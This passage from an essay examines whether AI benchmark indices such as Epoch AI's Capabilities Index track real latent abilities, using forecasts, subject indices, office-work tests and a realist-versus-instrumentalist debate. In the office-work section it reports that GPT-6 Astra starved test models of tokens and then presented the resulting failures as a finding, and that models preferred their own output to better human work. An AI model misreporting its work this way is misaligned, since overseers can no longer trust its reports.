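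Both high forecasts use the same line to predict Elo from release date. If that line were the only source of error, both forecasts would have been too high or both too low, so at least one of the errors must come from the second step, which predicts the benchmark score from Elo. Pimpale and colleagues noticed that their high and low forecasts for Cybench were close together, probably because few people had yet worked hard on getting good results on it. Later work on scaffolds and prompts could explain why Cybench scores rose faster than expected. Running the original simple scaffold on newer AI models would test this explanation. If it is right, their scores should be much closer to the low forecast.

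Only the second step bears directly on realism. The first is a forecast of how quickly developers will improve their models, and it can fail whether or not the models have latent abilities. According to Epoch AI, the highest score on its Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts could be too low because they had fitted them mostly to models from before this change. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the index, above even the trend for reasoning models.

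The forecast for RE-Bench was a score of 0.73 in January 2026, where 1 is the level of human experts. It is harder to check because METR, which created the benchmark, has since used its tasks mainly as part of the larger set it uses to estimate time horizons. It would also have been a weak test. Pimpale and colleagues expected models to reach the expert level around December 2026, but their 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so almost any plausible result would have been consistent with it.

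### Different leaders in different subjects

Forecasts can also extend from one subject to another. If one dimension were enough, the AI model with the higher general score would be expected to do better in every subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a case where this fails. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a general index of 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra also set a record in mathematics with 170, but in software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167.

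A subject index uses the same scale as the general index, so Astra's 170 in mathematics means its maths scores are what Epoch AI would expect from a model with a general index of 170. If models differed along only one dimension, each model's subject indices would match its general index apart from noise. Astra's mathematics index was 4 points above its general index and its software engineering index was 2 points below, while Fable 5.1's software engineering index was 3 points above its general index.

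These gaps are tiny compared with the full range of Epoch AI's table, but that range includes models that hardly anyone would use today. It runs from 54, for a small model from 2023, to 162, for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. At 14 points a year, a 2-point lead equals about seven weeks of progress and a 3-point lead about eleven. Near the middle of the scale, a 3-point difference in the index changes the expected score by about 16 percentage points on ARC-AGI, which has a steep curve, and by 6 on WeirdML, whose curve is shallower.

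The gaps are also small compared with the index's uncertainty. The 90% intervals for leading models extend about 3 points either way. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, has an estimate of 161 and an interval of 159 to 164. If the errors for two such models were independent, a 2-point lead would have about three chances in four of being real. The lead may be more certain than that, because some of the error is shared. Epoch AI fixes its scale with two older models, so any error in the size of a point shifts all the newest models in the same direction. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new version of the index allows direct comparisons between models, which can take shared errors into account.

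Subject indices are usually less certain than the general index because they use fewer benchmarks. For a subject index, Epoch AI requires an AI model to have scores between 5% and 95% on only two benchmarks in that subject.

The intervals don't cover every source of error, including the choice of how to treat perfect scores, which Tim H (2026) discusses in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The equation can't produce a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI replaces perfect scores with 99.9%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, a score of 99.9% taken alone implies a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% implies 22 points. A model's other scores and the allowance for noise reduce the effect. The choice matters most for the strongest models, which have the most near-perfect scores.

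Estimates also change when Epoch AI adds data and refits the index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Astra had risen to 169 and Fable 5.1 to 166 by October 23. The models' order did not change, but their scores shifted by as much as the gaps between them.

In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, chip design and biology. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was bad at software engineering. On its own, that reversal could be noise, but it matches the faint second component Burnham found in 2025, which separated Claude models, stronger at agent tasks, from OpenAI models, stronger at the hardest maths. Astra and Fable 5.1 came out after Burnham's analysis and were tested on a different benchmark, yet they differ in the same direction.

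This modestly supports a second dimension, though that dimension may reflect what each company focuses on in training rather than an ability. The subject indices also aren't held-out forecasts, because the general index already includes the maths and software benchmarks. A better test would compute the general index without any software benchmarks and use it to forecast scores on them.

### Office work at Epoch AI

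Benchmarks resemble mathematics or programming exercises more than they resemble ordinary work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons why benchmark scores may not carry over to ordinary work. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train AI models for them, much as schools prepare students for the SAT.

In October 2026, they published results for six AI models on 11 tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers and the design of research projects. The models each had their own workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task, without human help.

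The score was the share of Epoch AI's requirements for human work that an output met. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every output, and the requirements the models met may have been the easier ones, so the score doesn't mean they could do 65% of the job.

Astra ran a pilot experiment that gave the AI models under test too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about them. Fable 5.1 designed a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch AI's style. In general, the models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks requiring judgement.

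The October results fit the index fairly well. The top two models on the staff tasks were within three index points of each other. Open-weight models, which generally have lower index values, did poorly even on well-defined tasks.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported a larger discrepancy. Staff graded the models' work by hand and gave GPT-6.2 Astra an average of 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie on the index. None of the six AI models tested met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stay with their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

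Other tests of office work also give mixed results. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, runs an evaluation that simulates projects with thousands of source files and several weeks of work. GPT-6 Astra did better overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but worse on presentation quality. If one ability determined every result, we would expect the stronger model to do better on both.

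### Why one pair of AI models can't settle the question

Equally capable AI models can get different scores under a one-dimensional model, which predicts their average results and allows for error on each test. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 is therefore not clear evidence that the index failed.

Suppose the two models are equally capable, and each one's score on a task varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of 25 points. With 11 tasks and one attempt at each, as in October, the difference between their averages would have a standard deviation of about 11 points, and a gap of at least 17 points in either direction would occur about 11% of the time. Such gaps would be more common if a model that did well or badly on one task tended to do the same on similar tasks. Six AI models also form 15 pairs, and people tend to notice the most surprising one.

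The near-tie on the index is also uncertain. If the staff tasks had ARC-AGI's slope, a 4-point difference in the index would produce scores of 65% and 82%. Each model's estimate has an interval of about 3 points either way, so two models with equal estimates could differ by 4 points. If the tasks had WeirdML's slope, the difference would have to be about 11 points, which is much harder to reconcile with a near-tie.

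Kan and colleagues' results also show why a single comparison is not enough to reject a one-dimensional model. On their tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra came first, ahead of Fable 5.2, but two nearly equal AI models should often change places from one test to another. Stronger evidence would be errors that follow a repeated pattern across many AI models.

Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Removing such tasks helps researchers find out what AI models still can't do, but it makes progress harder to follow. If researchers keep removing the tasks that models master, a low average score partly reflects which tasks remain, and averages from different years aren't comparable.

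### When a reply becomes an excuse

A forecast depends on the claim that AI models have a few abilities, and also on assumptions about how many there are, which benchmarks represent them and how people run the test. When a forecast fails, a realist can blame any of these assumptions instead of the claim.

One reply to a failed forecast is that the capability model lacks a dimension, and this can be right. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory, proposed another planet, and found Neptune. Leverrier later proposed a planet called Vulcan to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but it did not exist. Both proposals were reasonable because astronomers could work out from them where to look.

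The same standard works for capability dimensions. A dimension that contrasts coding with maths, estimated from models released by 2025, can be used to make predictions about models released in 2026. If someone introduces a "staff-work dimension" only after the November results, it hasn't predicted anything. With six AI models and one average score for each, it would have one adjustable position per score, so it would fit any set of scores.

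A realist can also reply that the benchmarks are unrepresentative. *A benchmark is a sensor* compares benchmarks to instruments that are more sensitive to some capabilities than others. SWE-Bench Pro, for instance, responds strongly to agentic coding skill and less to maths skill. An index built mainly from tasks with clear answers may be a poor measure of judgement or design. To make this reply testable, the realist should say what a representative set would contain, and predict that adding such benchmarks to the index will improve forecasts of work outside the index. If the forecasts don't improve, the reply has failed. If the realist then calls the new set unrepresentative too, no result could count against realism.

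Instrumentalists can explain failures more easily, since they expect a summary of scores to become unreliable outside the range of the data. But this expectation is a testable prediction only if they say beforehand where the range ends. Otherwise they can call every success "compression" and every failure "out of range", and no result could prove them wrong. They could, for example, measure how similar each new task is to the existing benchmarks and predict that errors will rise steadily as similarity falls.

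Realists, by contrast, should expect a forecast to work across tasks that require the same abilities, even when the tasks look nothing alike, and it may fail across tasks that look similar but require different abilities. Games offer one way to test this. Epoch AI's researchers had AI models play Slay the Spire, a nearly ten-year-old strategy game, and its 2026 sequel. According to Mantell and Stewart, GPT-6 Astra won 35% of its games at the sequel's hardest difficulty. Since AI models know much less about the sequel, this suggests that the skill isn't only memorized knowledge of the first game. But the two games are similar, so an instrumentalist would expect this result too. Success at an unfamiliar kind of task would be more informative.

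### What record would favor either view

Single failures are easy to explain, so the record over many forecasts matters more. Before testing, researchers could register forecasts for a varied set of new tasks and define a hit as, say, an error of at most 5 points. Suppose a realist expects 80% of the forecasts to be hits, and an instrumentalist who thinks the tasks are out of range expects 50%. Each hit then multiplies the odds in favor of realism by 80/50, or 1.6, and each miss multiplies them by 20/50, or 0.4.

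| Hits in ten forecasts | Odds of realism multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.11 |
| 7 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 110 |

The percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes independent forecasts, which forecasts for ten similar office tasks wouldn't be. But it shows why the November result alone should change few people's views. One failed forecast lowers the odds by a factor of 2.5, and two successful ones raise them by more than that.

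The record should also include forecasts from simpler methods, such as a plain average of scores or the results of the most similar AI models. If these predicted unfamiliar work equally well, the successful forecasts would show that performance carries over between tasks, but would not favor latent abilities as the explanation. The record would favor realism most if a few dimensions, fixed in advance, kept predicting unfamiliar work better than the simpler methods, and if the remaining errors showed no pattern. It would favor instrumentalism if accuracy fell steadily as the work became less like the benchmarks and each new kind of work required another dimension.

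Even a perfect forecasting record wouldn't persuade a constructive empiricist that latent abilities are real, because they would predict the same successes as a realist. But it would count against the narrower kind of instrumentalist, who expects the pattern not to hold beyond the existing data.
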